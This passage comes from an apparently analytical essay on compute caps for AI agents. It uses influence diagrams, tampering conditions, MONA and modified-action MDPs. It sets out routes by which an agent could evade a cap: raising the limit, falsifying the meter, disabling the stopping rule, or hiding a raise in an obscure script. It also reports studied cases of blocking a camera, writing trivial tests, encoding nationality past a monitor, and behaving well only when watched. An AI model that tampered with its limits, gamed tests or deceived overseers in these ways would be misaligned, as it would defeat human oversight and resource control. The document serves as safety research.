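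The result also depends on which alternatives the test includes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both outcomes if the alternative is having no job, but only the second if the alternative is another job with the same pay. If raising the cap is compared with doing nothing, the agent intends to do the work but not to change the cap under the additive test, because an idle agent earns nothing even with a cap of 10. It intends to change the cap, under this test, only if the alternatives include working under the existing cap.

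An agent can intend to change a cap even if it has no instrumental control incentive on it, because tests of intent use the agent's beliefs. An agent that wrongly believes it has a 50% chance of raising a secure cap will spend a unit trying, and will earn 0.5 instead of the 0.6 it would have earned by not trying. Carey and Ward and colleagues prove that the path rule also applies to intent, but the designer has to apply it to a diagram of what the agent believes.

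An agent's beliefs are hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test, in which an experimenter guarantees the result and watches whether the agent changes its behaviour. In one trial, they told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said "banana", but kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead. For a capped agent, the experimenter could set the cap to 10 in advance and check whether the agent still spends a unit on raising it.

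The test can mislead. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably drew attention to what the instructions were for, but a naive reading of the test would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user.

### Caps that don't bind

With a cap of 12, the agent can finish its 10-unit task, so it has no reason to seek a higher cap. But it may still have a reason to stop anyone from lowering it.

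Suppose the agent can send a report of its usage, and the billing service cuts the cap from 12 to 6 if it does. The report uses no compute and doesn't help with the task. The agent earns 1.0 if it sends no report and 0.6 if it sends one. It would also earn 0.6 if it sent no report but the cap fell to 6 anyway, so it has an instrumental control incentive on the cap. It also passes both tests of intent, because its only reason not to send the report is to keep the higher cap. This incentive doesn't show up in the shadow price, which is zero at 12, because the shadow price measures the effect of small changes to the cap and this cut is large.

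A generous cap can even reduce how much the agent loses by protecting its resources. Let r be the probability that someone will cut the cap to 6 unless the agent spends a unit to prevent it. An agent that does nothing earns 1 − 0.4r. With a cap of 12, an agent that spends the unit has 11 left and earns 1.0, so prevention is worthwhile whenever r is above zero. With a cap of 10, it would have only 9 left and earn 0.9, so prevention is worthwhile only when r is above 0.25.

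A designer who wants to remove the incentive with a high cap must therefore consider every level the agent's actions could produce. In this example, each level must leave at least 10 units for the task.

### Uncertain demand

An agent can have a reason to raise its cap even when the cap is high enough for most tasks. Suppose a task needs 10 units one time in ten and 5 units otherwise, and the agent's utility is the share of the task it completes. As before, the agent can spend one unit to raise the cap from 6 to 10, but it has to decide before it knows which kind of task it has.

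| Units the task needs | Probability | Share completed, cap left at 6 | Share completed, cap raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Expected utility | | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The cap of 6 units is above the average demand of 5.5, but the agent still does better by raising it. The shadow price at 6 is 0.01, a tenth of its value in the running example, because an extra unit helps only one time in ten. The threshold for q is still 0.25, because the unit spent on an attempt also matters only one time in ten. If the attempt fails, the agent still has 5 units, enough for the smaller task.

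The agent would try to raise its cap less often if it learned what the task needs before deciding. When the task needs 5 units, the agent completes it with or without the raise, so it has no incentive to change the cap. When the task needs 10, raising the cap increases its utility from 0.6 to 0.9. Its overall expected utility is still 0.99, but it has a reason to raise the cap in only a tenth of cases.

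A designer could also set the cap at 10, the most that any task needs. This would remove the agent's reason to raise it, but the agent wouldn't need the extra 5 units on nine tasks out of ten.

### Extra checking

For some tasks, such as recounting the 32 paperclips made by Bostrom's agent, more compute may always help. Suppose an agent that spends $C$ units of compute on checking succeeds with probability $1 - 2^{-C}$, so each extra unit halves its chance of failure. With a cap of 6, it fails one time in 64. If it spends one unit on raising the cap to 10, it has 9 left for checking and fails one time in 512.

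The seventh unit raises the probability of success by 1/128, the eighth by 1/256, and so on. The value of each unit falls quickly but never reaches zero, so every cap is binding. If the agent can always spend one unit to try to raise its cap by 4, trying is worthwhile when q is above 8/15, however high the cap already is. With a cap of 60, a sure raise would reduce the chance of failure by less than one in a billion billion, but an exact maximiser would still pursue it. But if each attempt also reduced utility by 0.001, even a sure raise would no longer be worthwhile once the cap reached 10.

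The closest published result is Bingham's lemma that taking more measurements never reduces the information they provide about an unknown quantity. The lemma doesn't guarantee that another measurement will add any information. For instance, repeating a check that always makes the same mistake wouldn't help, so the formula fits only if each check can catch errors that the earlier ones missed.

The benefits of checking also don't have to shrink steadily. Bingham shows that two measurements can be worth more together than the sum of their separate values, even in a simple model where the unknown is the sum of the measured quantities plus noise. If a useful check needs several measurements and the cap allows only some of them, one more unit may be worth very little while a larger increase is worth a lot. So to estimate how much an agent would gain from a higher cap, a designer should measure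 its performance at several much higher caps as well as at a cap one unit higher.

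## Separating the limit, the meter and the stopping rule

So far the node L has stood for the whole cap mechanism. A real mechanism has at least three parts, and an agent might gain by changing any of them.

*Setting Limits*, a documentation page for an evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a token limit in which the parts are easy to see. An evaluator stores a number, such as 500,000 tokens, and can supply a formula for what to count, such as every output token but only a tenth of the input tokens. The tool keeps a running total, checks it against the stored number whenever the agent calls the language model, and ends the run if the total is too high. The Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2* describes similar parts for memory. One file holds the limit for a group of processes, a second, read-only file reports how much memory they are using, and a routine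 called the OOM killer ends processes when the group reaches the limit and its use can't be reduced.

In the diagram below, each part has its own node. M is the meter's workings, L is the stored limit and S is the stopping rule, and together they make up the cap mechanism. E is the amount the agent has actually used by the time of a check, R is the meter's reading, and T is the stop signal. As before, D is the decision, C is the work done and U is utility.

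```
              M       L   S
              ↓        ↘ ↙
  D ──→ E ──→ R ──────→ T ──→ C ──→ U
```

For readability, the drawing omits five arrows, four from D (to M, L, S and C) and one from E to C.

| Arrows | What they represent |
|---|---|
| D → E | The agent's plan determines how much it has used by the check. |
| E → R and M → R | The reading depends on actual use and on how the meter turns use into a number. |
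| R → T, L → T and S → T | The rule compares the reading with the limit and sends a stop signal if the reading has reached it. |
| T → C | An agent that receives the signal does no more work. |
| E → C | The units used before the check have already produced some work. |
| D → C | The plan determines how much work the agent gets from each unit. |
| C → U | The agent gets utility from the work. |
| D → M, D → L and D → S | The agent can change the cap mechanism. |

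In a running system, resource use affects the meter reading, the reading affects the stop signal, and the signal affects later use. An influence diagram can't contain a cycle, so this one shows a single check, with use before it and finished work after it. A diagram of a system with many checks would repeat E, R and T for each one.

R differs from M much as an object-level variable differs from a mechanism variable in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). In the paper's example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right and sometimes slips the other way. Its final position in one trial is an object-level variable, while the probability of slipping is a mechanism variable, which determines how position depends on choice. Similarly, overwriting one reading changes R, but recalibrating the meter changes M and therefore every later reading.

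The cap diagram differs from their scheme in two ways. Their scheme gives each variable a single mechanism, but the cap diagram separates the limit from the stopping rule because an agent might be able to change only one of them. The cap diagram also adds arrows from object-level variables to mechanisms, which their scheme lacks, because the agent may change the mechanism during a run. M, L and S are therefore ordinary chance nodes in the cap diagram.

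### Thrift and tampering

Even if the agent can't change the cap mechanism, the path D → E → R → T → C → U still runs through actual use, the reading and the stop signal, so the path rule permits an instrumental control incentive on all three. A designer can't remove this path without breaking the cap. If use didn't affect the reading, the meter would measure nothing. If the reading didn't affect the signal, the agent could use any amount, and if the signal didn't affect the work, the agent would keep working after the stop signal.

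The incentive is usually harmless, because an agent with a cap should economise. Suppose a task has two parts, each worth 0.3, and the system checks a 6-unit cap between them. A wordy method uses 6 units on the first part, so the rule stops the agent, which earns 0.3. A concise method uses 3 units on each part and earns 0.6. Now suppose the agent uses the concise method, but the reading at the check is 6, as it would have been under the wordy method. The rule stops the agent after the first part, and the agent earns 0.3 instead of 0.6. It therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the reading. By the same calculation, it also has one on actual use and on the stop signal.

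Designers often ask for this behaviour. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), a prompt shows an agent how many tokens it has left after each step and instructs it to decide in advance how many the next step will use. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents have a budget of 5 million weighted tokens and can check what remains at any time. Output tokens count twice as much as new input tokens, and cached input tokens count a tenth as much. If a new input token counts as one, an agent that reads the same million tokens five times uses its whole budget without caching, but only 1.4 million if the tokens come from the cache the last four times. Caching lowers the meter reading without tampering, since the weights reflect what the tokens contribute to the cost of running the model.

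A low reading isn't even good evidence of thrift. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research* (2026) describes two agents that could check their tokens, external compute and time whenever they liked. Both finished with more than half of their API budget unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the work again. The paper attributes this to agents being bad at judging how much they can do in a few hours. A designer who sees a low reading would have to rule out both thrift and this kind of misjudgment before suspecting the meter.

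The nodes for the cap mechanism don't have this problem. Under the path rule, the agent can have an incentive on them only if its decision can affect the mechanism. In the two-part task, the limit, the meter's workings and the stopping rule are the same whichever method the agent uses, so it has no incentive on any of them. So to separate tampering from thrift, the designer has to test M, L and S and leave out E, R and T.

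### Which influences count as tampering

The reward tampering paper uses a similar diagram. Everitt and colleagues start with a Markov decision process, in which an agent's actions change the state of the world and each state produces a reward. They then add a node at each time step for the implemented reward function, the program that currently computes the reward. This program may differ from the intended reward function, and both the agent and the user can change it between steps. The agent can therefore get more reward by doing the task (action → state → reward) or by tampering with the reward function (action → reward function → reward). The second path shows that tampering may be an instrumental goal.

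The agent is supposed to let the user correct its reward function, so not every influence on that function is tampering. Everitt and colleagues therefore add a list of "intended-RF conditions", under which the user expects the implemented function to match the intended one, at least eventually. In the grid world described earlier, the conditions are that the agent passes the user and stays off the reward tiles. An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by making one of these conditions fail.

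A designer could write similar conditions for a cap:

- Only people with the authority to change the stored limit do so, and the agent doesn't obstruct or deceive them.
- The reading matches actual use to within a margin that the designer accepts.
- The rule stops the agent whenever the reading reaches the limit.

These conditions separate cases that the formal test treats alike. Suppose the agent spends a unit on an honest request for a higher limit, and an operator agrees to raise it from 6 to 10. The agent earns 0.9 and has an instrumental control incentive on the limit, just as if it had changed the limit itself, but it breaks none of the conditions. By contrast, an agent that withholds a usage report so that the billing service won't lower its limit breaks the first condition, even though the stored limit stays the same. The grid-world agent that avoids the user is a similar case.

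The condition on the meter is harder to apply. Everitt and colleagues discuss a related problem, tampering with the input to a reward function, such as when a self-driving car exploits a GPS bug to appear to have reached its destination. They say an agent tampers in this way if it pushes the relationship between the observation and the task-relevant features of the world outside its intended range. Putting a picture in front of a camera therefore counts as tampering, even though the camera is working as designed.

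For the same reason, M should represent the relationship between actual use and the reading, not just the meter's code. The UK AISI tool has a limit on working time that excludes time spent waiting, for example for a person to approve an action. If a background process keeps running during the wait, its work isn't counted either. An agent that did 4 of its 10 units of work this way would have only 60% of its use recorded, without changing any code. Whether this counts as tampering depends on the margin the designer has accepted. UK AISI's documentation warns that a run can last much longer than its working limit, and advises evaluators to set an ordinary time limit as well.

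Everitt and colleagues also point out that an agent may have a reason not to corrupt observations that it needs for planning. That reason is unlikely to protect a meter, because an agent that knows the meter shows only 60% of its use can divide the reading by 0.6 to get the true figure.

An agent can sometimes get around a cap without tampering. The UK AISI tool can also limit turns, where a turn is one model response of any length. An agent that writes longer responses gets more done in each turn, and the turn count is still correct. If the designer wanted to limit compute, the agent has exploited a bad choice of measure. Everitt and colleagues would call this gaming, and tests on the cap mechanism won't detect it.

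### A cap has to affect the world

The two diagrams differ most in what the reward function and the cap do. Everitt and colleagues assume that the implemented reward function is "private" to the agent, meaning that no arrow runs from it to any later state of the world, so it can affect the world only through the agent's actions. This is often reasonable for a program that computes a score, since changing the reward for a diamond doesn't move any diamonds. But the assumption can fail, for instance if an agent changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate with them.

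A binding cap can't be private in this sense, because it stops the agent and so changes how much work gets done. The diagram therefore has to include a path from the stored limit through the stop signal to the work. In practice, only caps too high to stop the agent satisfy the assumption.

The paper also assumes that the reward for a state depends only on the state. This assumption does carry over, because the capped agent's utility of C/10 depends only on the work done and not on the limit.

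Some of the paper's guarantees also depend on privacy. One design it proposes is an agent that judges future outcomes by its current reward function. Such an agent gains nothing from a future reward function that gives the same outcomes higher scores. But a capped agent that judges outcomes by its current formula, C/10, still prefers 9 units of work to 6, so it has a use for a higher limit.

### Three routes past the same cap

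With separate nodes for the three parts, we can calculate whether the agent has an incentive on each of them. Suppose that the machine has only 10 units of compute in total, and that the agent in the running example can spend 1 unit on any one of the following:

- raising the stored limit from 6 to 10
- making the meter record only 60% of all use, including the unit it has just spent
- switching off the stopping rule

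If the system checks the reading after every unit, the number of units the agent can use, N, depends only on the cap mechanism. Let m be the share of use that the meter records, and let k be the number of units the agent spends on changing the mechanism. Then

$$N = \begin{cases} \min(10,\ L/m) & \text{if the stopping rule is on} \\ 10 & \text{if it is off} \end{cases} \qquad C = N - k$$

| Plan | Stored limit | Share recorded | Stopping rule | Units available | Utility |
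|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the cap alone | 6 | 100% | on | 6 | 0.6 |
| Raise the limit | 10 | 100% | on | 10 | 0.9 |
| Change the meter | 6 | 60% | on | 10 | 0.9 |
| Switch off the rule | 6 | 100% | off | 10 | 0.9 |

The routes are equally good only because the machine has no more than 10 units. If it had an eleventh, an agent that switched off the rule could do all 10 units of work and earn 1.0.

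An optimal agent will tamper with some part of the mechanism, because every way of tampering earns more than the 0.6 it would get by leaving the cap alone. The next table shows what each plan would earn if some parts of the mechanism kept their original settings.

| Parts that keep their original settings | Raise the limit | Change the meter | Switch off the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored limit | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
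| Meter's workings | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Stopping rule | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable only if that variable makes a difference to what the agent earns under every optimal policy. One optimal policy is to change the meter, and the agent then earns 0.9 whether the stored limit is 6 or 10, so it has no instrumental control incentive on the limit. By the same reasoning, it has none on the meter or the stopping rule. Testing two parts together gives the same result, because the agent can always change the third.

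Carey extends the definition to sets of variables. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a set if, under every optimal policy, utility changes when all the variables in the set together take the values they would have had under another action. When all three parts return to their original settings, each plan and any random mixture of the plans earns 0.5 instead of 0.9, so the agent has this incentive on the set.

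A designer therefore has to test the parts of the cap mechanism as a set. A designer who tested them one at a time would find no incentive on any of them, even though every optimal policy tampers with the cap. The path rule doesn't have this problem. Carey proves that a diagram permits an incentive on a set if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to utility through at least one member of the set, and here such a path runs through each part.

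Every route works by delaying the stop signal, but testing that signal alone isn't enough to distinguish tampering from thrift. If the signal came after 6 units, as it would have without tampering, each plan would earn 0.5, so the agent has an incentive on the signal, but so does the thrifty agent with the two-part task.

### Blocking one route at a time

Even if the designer makes it impossible for the agent to change the stored limit, the agent can change the meter or switch off the stopping rule, so it still earns 0.9.

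| Parts the agent can change | Best utility | Smallest set with an incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Limit, meter and rule | 0.9 | all three |
| Meter and rule | 0.9 | meter and rule |
| Meter only | 0.9 | meter |
| None | 0.6 | none |

Protecting the limit and the stopping rule leaves the agent exactly as well off as before, but it creates an instrumental control incentive on the meter alone, where there was none, although the meter hasn't changed. Conversely, an agent that can change only its limit has an incentive on the limit, but this disappears if the agent also gains access to the meter. Less security can therefore improve the results of an audit that tests each part separately.

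Exact ties like this are unlikely in practice, but a similar problem arises without them. Suppose raising the limit still uses 1 unit, while each of the other routes uses 2. Raising the limit is then the only optimal policy, and the limit is the only single part with an incentive. Protecting the limit would reduce the agent's best utility only from 0.9 to 0.8, because either of the other routes would still leave 8 units for the task. Testing single parts therefore identifies only the route that uses the fewest units.

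A test of intent is more useful than the incentive test for finding out which route a particular agent chose and why, because it starts from the policy the agent actually follows. The incentive test has to consider all the optimal policies, and it isn't unusual for an agent to have several. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender system that does equally well by showing users what they like or by showing them addictive content. Suppose the capped agent changes its meter and earns 0.9, when leaving the cap alone would earn 0.6. If the meter recorded 60% of use even without the agent's change, leaving the cap alone would earn 1.0, which is more than 0.9. If the meter went back to normal after the agent had spent its unit, changing it would earn 0.5, which is less than 0.6. By both the additive and the subtractive test, the agent intends to change the meter. It doesn't intend to change the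 limit or the rule, since its plan leaves them as they were.

Testing the whole set can also show that an agent gains nothing from its effect on the cap, even when it has an incentive on each part. Suppose an agent that can't tamper with its cap can switch to a billing plan with a limit of 9 that counts each unit as 1.5. The agent still gets 6 units, but the new plan also gives it saved results worth 2 units of work, so it switches and earns 0.8. If only the limit went back to its old setting, the agent would have 4 units and earn 0.6. If only the way of counting went back, it would have 9 units and earn 1.0. If both went back, it would still earn 0.8. There is therefore an instrumental control incentive on each part but not on the two together. This is the right result, because the agent switches only for the saved results.

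The result for a set depends on whether the designer included every part that matters. Suppose the mechanism has a fourth part, such as a list of processes that the stopping rule ignores, and the agent can spend 1 unit to add itself to the list. On Linux, for example, the OOM killer never ends a process that has a certain protective setting. Joining the list would also earn 0.9, and the agent would then have no need to change the limit, the meter or the rest of the stopping rule. A test of the original three parts would find no incentive, even though the agent tampers with its cap under every optimal policy.

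## Caps that apply over several steps

So far the agent has made a single choice about its cap before starting work. An agent that works in several steps can raise its cap at one step and use the extra resources at a later one, so the diagram needs a separate node for the cap at each step.

Suppose the agent does two tasks, one per step. Doing C units of work on a task is worth C/10, up to 10 units. The cap is 6 units per step, and unused units don't carry over. The agent can spend 1 unit in step one to raise step two's cap to 10.

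```
    D1 ───→ C1 ───→ U1
     │
     ↓
    L2 ───→ C2 ───→ U2
             ↑
    D2 ──────┘
```

The numbers in the node names show the step. The drawing leaves out the cap for step one, which stays at 6.

| Choice in step one | Work in step one | Cap in step two | Work in step two | Total work | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the cap alone | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Raise it | 5 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |

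If the agent raised the cap but step two's cap stayed at 6, it would do 5 + 6 = 11 units and earn 1.1 instead of 1.5. The higher cap is therefore worth 0.4 to it, the same as in the running example.

A lasting raise is worth more in a longer run. Over n steps, attempting one in step one uses 1 unit and adds 4(n − 1) units if it works, so an attempt that works with probability q is worthwhile when q is above 1/(4(n − 1)). This threshold is 0.25 for two steps and 0.025 for eleven.

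In the time-indexed diagrams of the reward tampering paper by Everitt and colleagues, the next state of the world depends only on the current state and action. For a capped agent, the state must therefore include anything about the cap that carries over from one step to the next, such as the time left on a temporary raise.

### Incentives with more than one decision

The definition of an instrumental control incentive covers models with one decision. With two decisions, the value of the agent's first action may depend on its second. If the agent will do nothing in step two, a higher cap is useless to it, so its best choice in step one is to leave the cap unchanged.

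Carey extends the definition by taking a policy, holding its rules fixed for every decision except one, and applying the single-decision test to that one. This gives four versions of the incentive, depending on which policies must pass the test. A stands for "all" and E for "exists".

| Version | The test must succeed for |
|---|---|
| A-pre-optimal | every policy |
| A-optimal | every optimal policy |
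| E-optimal | at least one optimal policy |
| E-pre-optimal | at least one policy |

The two "optimal" versions describe a fully trained agent, and the other two also allow for an agent that still makes mistakes.

Carey's example is a combination lock that opens on 9, 9. The agent chooses the digits in order and earns 1 if the lock opens. Every optimal policy starts with a 9, and the second digit then decides whether the lock opens, so the agent has an A-optimal incentive on the second digit. If the agent starts with an 8, the second digit makes no difference, so the A-pre-optimal incentive is absent. Each version in the table implies the ones below it, because every optimal policy is a policy and at least one optimal policy exists. The E-optimal and E-pre-optimal incentives are therefore present too.

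The four versions can all give different results for a capped agent. Suppose that in step two the agent can work under its cap, sit idle, or work on a rented machine outside the cap, and that it chooses without checking its cap. The table shows the agent's incentive in step one on its step-two cap, under each version.

| Work possible on the rented machine | Best plans | A-pre-optimal | A-optimal | E-optimal | E-pre-optimal |
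|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Raise the cap and use it (15 units) | absent | present | present | present |
| 9 units | Raise the cap and use it, or leave it and rent (15 units) | absent | absent | present | present |
| 10 units | Leave the cap and rent (16 units) | absent | absent | absent | present |

In the last row, a fully trained agent has no use for a higher cap. But a higher cap is useful to an agent that hasn't yet discovered the rented machine, and that agent might learn to raise its cap before it learns to rent.

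A designer who wants to exclude the incentive throughout training therefore has to exclude the E-pre-optimal version, which is the easiest to satisfy. Carey proves that the path rule can do this. The designer picks one decision, redraws all the other decisions as chance nodes, and looks for a directed path from the chosen decision through the cap to utility. If there is no such path, all four versions of the incentive are absent at that decision. The method works because a chance node can follow any rule, including whatever rule the agent might use at the decision it replaces.

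The designer has to repeat the check for each decision and include paths that run through the agent's own later decisions. Suppose an agent can't change its cap in step one but can find a password that lets it raise the cap in step two and use the extra resources in step three. A path then runs from the first decision through the password and the second decision to the cap, so the diagram permits an incentive to change the cap even at the first decision.

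Some paths of this kind are harmless. Everitt and colleagues note that if a variable affects utility only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. A budget display that only the agent reads is one example. The agent might spend a unit to make the display more accurate, but would gain nothing by falsifying it. If the stopping rule also used the display, the agent could gain by making it understate resource use.

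### Planning horizon

An agent whose score covers only step one leaves the cap alone, because it does 6 units in that step if it leaves the cap alone and 5 if it changes it. For that decision, U2 is no longer a utility node, so no path runs through step two's cap to utility, and by the path rule the agent has no incentive to change that cap. If a separate score then covers step two, the agent does 6 units there as well, for a total of 12 instead of the 15 it would do by changing the cap.

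This works only because the agent spends units on the raise in one step and benefits in the next. In the running example both happen in the same step, so an agent scored on that step compares 9 units with 6 and raises its cap. The designer could divide the run into steps of one unit each. A unit of work would then earn 0.1 immediately and a unit spent on the cap would earn nothing, so an agent that looked only one unit ahead would never raise it.

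But an agent that looks three units ahead would raise the cap. It can work until it has one unit left, then compare doing one last unit of work with raising the cap and doing two more. A safe horizon has to be short compared with the time a raise takes to pay off, and that time can be much shorter than the run.

Discounting, which gives later steps less weight, is a less reliable remedy. If each step counts for a fraction γ of the one before, the raise in the two-step case is worthwhile when γ is above 0.25. In an endless run with a lasting raise, the threshold falls to 0.2, so discounting would have to remove at least four fifths of the value at every step to make the raise not worthwhile.

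A short horizon also discourages useful preparation. Suppose the agent can spend 1 unit in step one on saving results that will be worth 4 units of work in step two. It would do 5 units and then the equivalent of 10, the same total as with a raised cap, but an agent scored only on step one wouldn't bother. (An agent that planned as if its present cap would last would save the results and leave the cap alone.)

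### Short horizons with long-term approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep some of this foresight. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains an agent to choose the action with the highest value of

$$r^I + r^A$$

at each step. Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without observing what the action leads to. In the two-step case, an overseer who likes saved results but sees no merit in a higher cap might give these scores:

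| Action in step one | Immediate reward | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only work | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Save results for step two | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Raise step two's cap | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The agent saves the results. Ordinary reinforcement learning over both steps would value the last two actions equally, since each leads to a total of 1.5. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the raise as tampering. If the agent hid the raise in a script that the overseer couldn't follow, the overseer would have no reason to approve of the script, and the agent would gain nothing by running it.

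The overseer has to judge more than how much work will get done. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future reward expected under an optimal policy, the method produces an optimal policy for the original task. That is reassuring when the original reward is sound, but the capped agent earns more reward by raising the cap than by doing nothing about step two. An overseer who predicted work perfectly and cared about nothing else would also give the raise 0.4, and the agent would again have an incentive to raise its cap.

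Farquhar and colleagues also apply the path rule to influence diagrams of ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA. Under the rule, an ordinary agent can have an instrumental control incentive on every later state and reward, but a MONA agent can have one only on the current state, the current reward and the approval. The MONA agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about an action, but not by setting up a better score for later.

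#### The experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings, one of which resembles a cap. In Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, which in effect limits the agent to one box. The agent can get around the limit by blocking the camera's view with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole.

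With accurate approval, agents that looked one move ahead pushed in a single box as intended, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. With noisier approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. When blocking the camera took more boxes, agents began blocking it only at longer horizons. This suggests that a capped agent could safely look further ahead if raising the cap took more preparation.

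Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final figures for neural-network agents from the original team's released data. With ordinary training, agents blocked the camera in 91.5% of runs and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and accurate approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath then replaced the accurate approval with a learned model of it. The best such agent never blocked the camera, but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It may have needed more training, since Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work.

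The other two settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests. For a sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers prompted it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They believe this affected what it learned.

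In the other setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the best possible average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the MONA agent scored about that. The ordinary agent scored more by writing more negative summaries for one nationality. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't catch this.

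The loan setting also showed how the method can fail. When approval depended on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary, the agent learned to encode nationality again. An overseer of a capped agent could make the same mistake by letting step two run and crediting step one with the work done in step two. Raising the cap would then score 1.5 (0.5 + 1.0), and leaving it alone would score 1.2 (0.6 + 0.6).

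#### The performance cost

An agent trained this way gives up any plan whose value the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts thought was a mistake until after the game. They prove that their method does at least as well as imitating the expert whose judgement supplies the approval, but expect it to earn less reward than ordinary training. They advised against using it for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also notes that the method lowers performance, but calls it a notable exception among ways of limiting optimisation, most of which had not been tested in frontier systems.

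The method doesn't guarantee that an agent will leave its cap alone. An agent might raise it because that looks good in the short term, or because of habits it acquired in other training. A longer horizon isn't always worse. Farquhar and colleagues construct a problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

### Enforcement as an override

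So far, we have modeled the cap as part of the agent's environment. We can also model it as replacing the agent's actions, as when the agent chooses to keep working and the cap makes it stop. What the agent learns about its cap then depends on how the training algorithm treats the replaced actions.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies this case with a "modified-action Markov decision process". This is an ordinary Markov decision process with one added function, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which gives the probability that action a happens in state s when the agent follows policy π. For a cap, the function gives "stop" a probability of 1 once use reaches the limit. Because the function depends on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who inspects or simulates the agent before letting it act.

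An agent can avoid an override in two ways. It can steer towards states where the override is weaker, for example by raising a limit in advance. It can also adjust its policy so that it doesn't trigger the override now, for example by appearing harmless to the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt call the incentives to do these an adversarial state incentive and an adversarial policy incentive, respectively.

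They compare four learning algorithms:

- **Q-learning** estimates the value of each action by assuming that the agent will take the best action at the next step, whether or not the override would allow it. It has neither incentive.
- **Virtual Sarsa** uses the next action that the policy would choose without the override, and also has neither incentive.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the next action that actually happens. It takes account of future overrides but not of one that applies now, so it can have only the state incentive.
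- **Evolution strategies** compare whole policies by the total reward they earn, and can have both incentives.

In the two-step case, suppose the agent always tries to do 10 units in step two. Q-learning ignores the override, so it values leaving the cap alone at 6 + 10 = 16 units. It values raising the cap at 5 + 10 = 15, so it leaves the cap alone. Empirical Sarsa values leaving the cap alone at 12 and raising it at 15, so it raises the cap.

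One condition of Langlois and Everitt's proof for Q-learning is that the agent carries out every action in every state again and again. A cap that always works never lets the agent do 10 units under a limit of 6, so the agent would never learn the value of that action. If its estimate of that value started at zero, it would plan on 6 units in step two and raise the cap after all. A designer could meet the condition by leaving the cap unenforced in some training runs.

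The training data must also record the action that was carried out, not the one the agent chose. If they record that the agent chose 10 units and got 6 done, Q-learning treats the cap as part of the environment and learns to raise it.

#### Results in small environments

Langlois and Everitt built an environment in which an agent chooses to do a task in simulation or in reality. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent earns −3. In 10% of cases, the environment sends the agent to the place it didn't choose. The average rewards below follow from these rules.

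| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | completes | exploits | 2.7 |

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. An agent that chose reality and always completed the task honestly would average 1.8, so evolution strategies scored higher by behaving well only when observed. Langlois and Everitt argue that the low-scoring agents may be the best to have, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

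Two more environments show the drawback of ignoring overrides. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions become random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky.

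A capped agent that ignored its cap would have a similar problem. It would have no reason to use the concise method in the two-part task described earlier, because the wordy method earns just as much without a cap. Kenton and colleagues redraw the model as a graph with mechanism variables, and likewise note that ignoring what is known about an override is generally suboptimal. So a designer who wants an agent that uses few resources can't just train it to ignore the cap.

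#### Language-model agents

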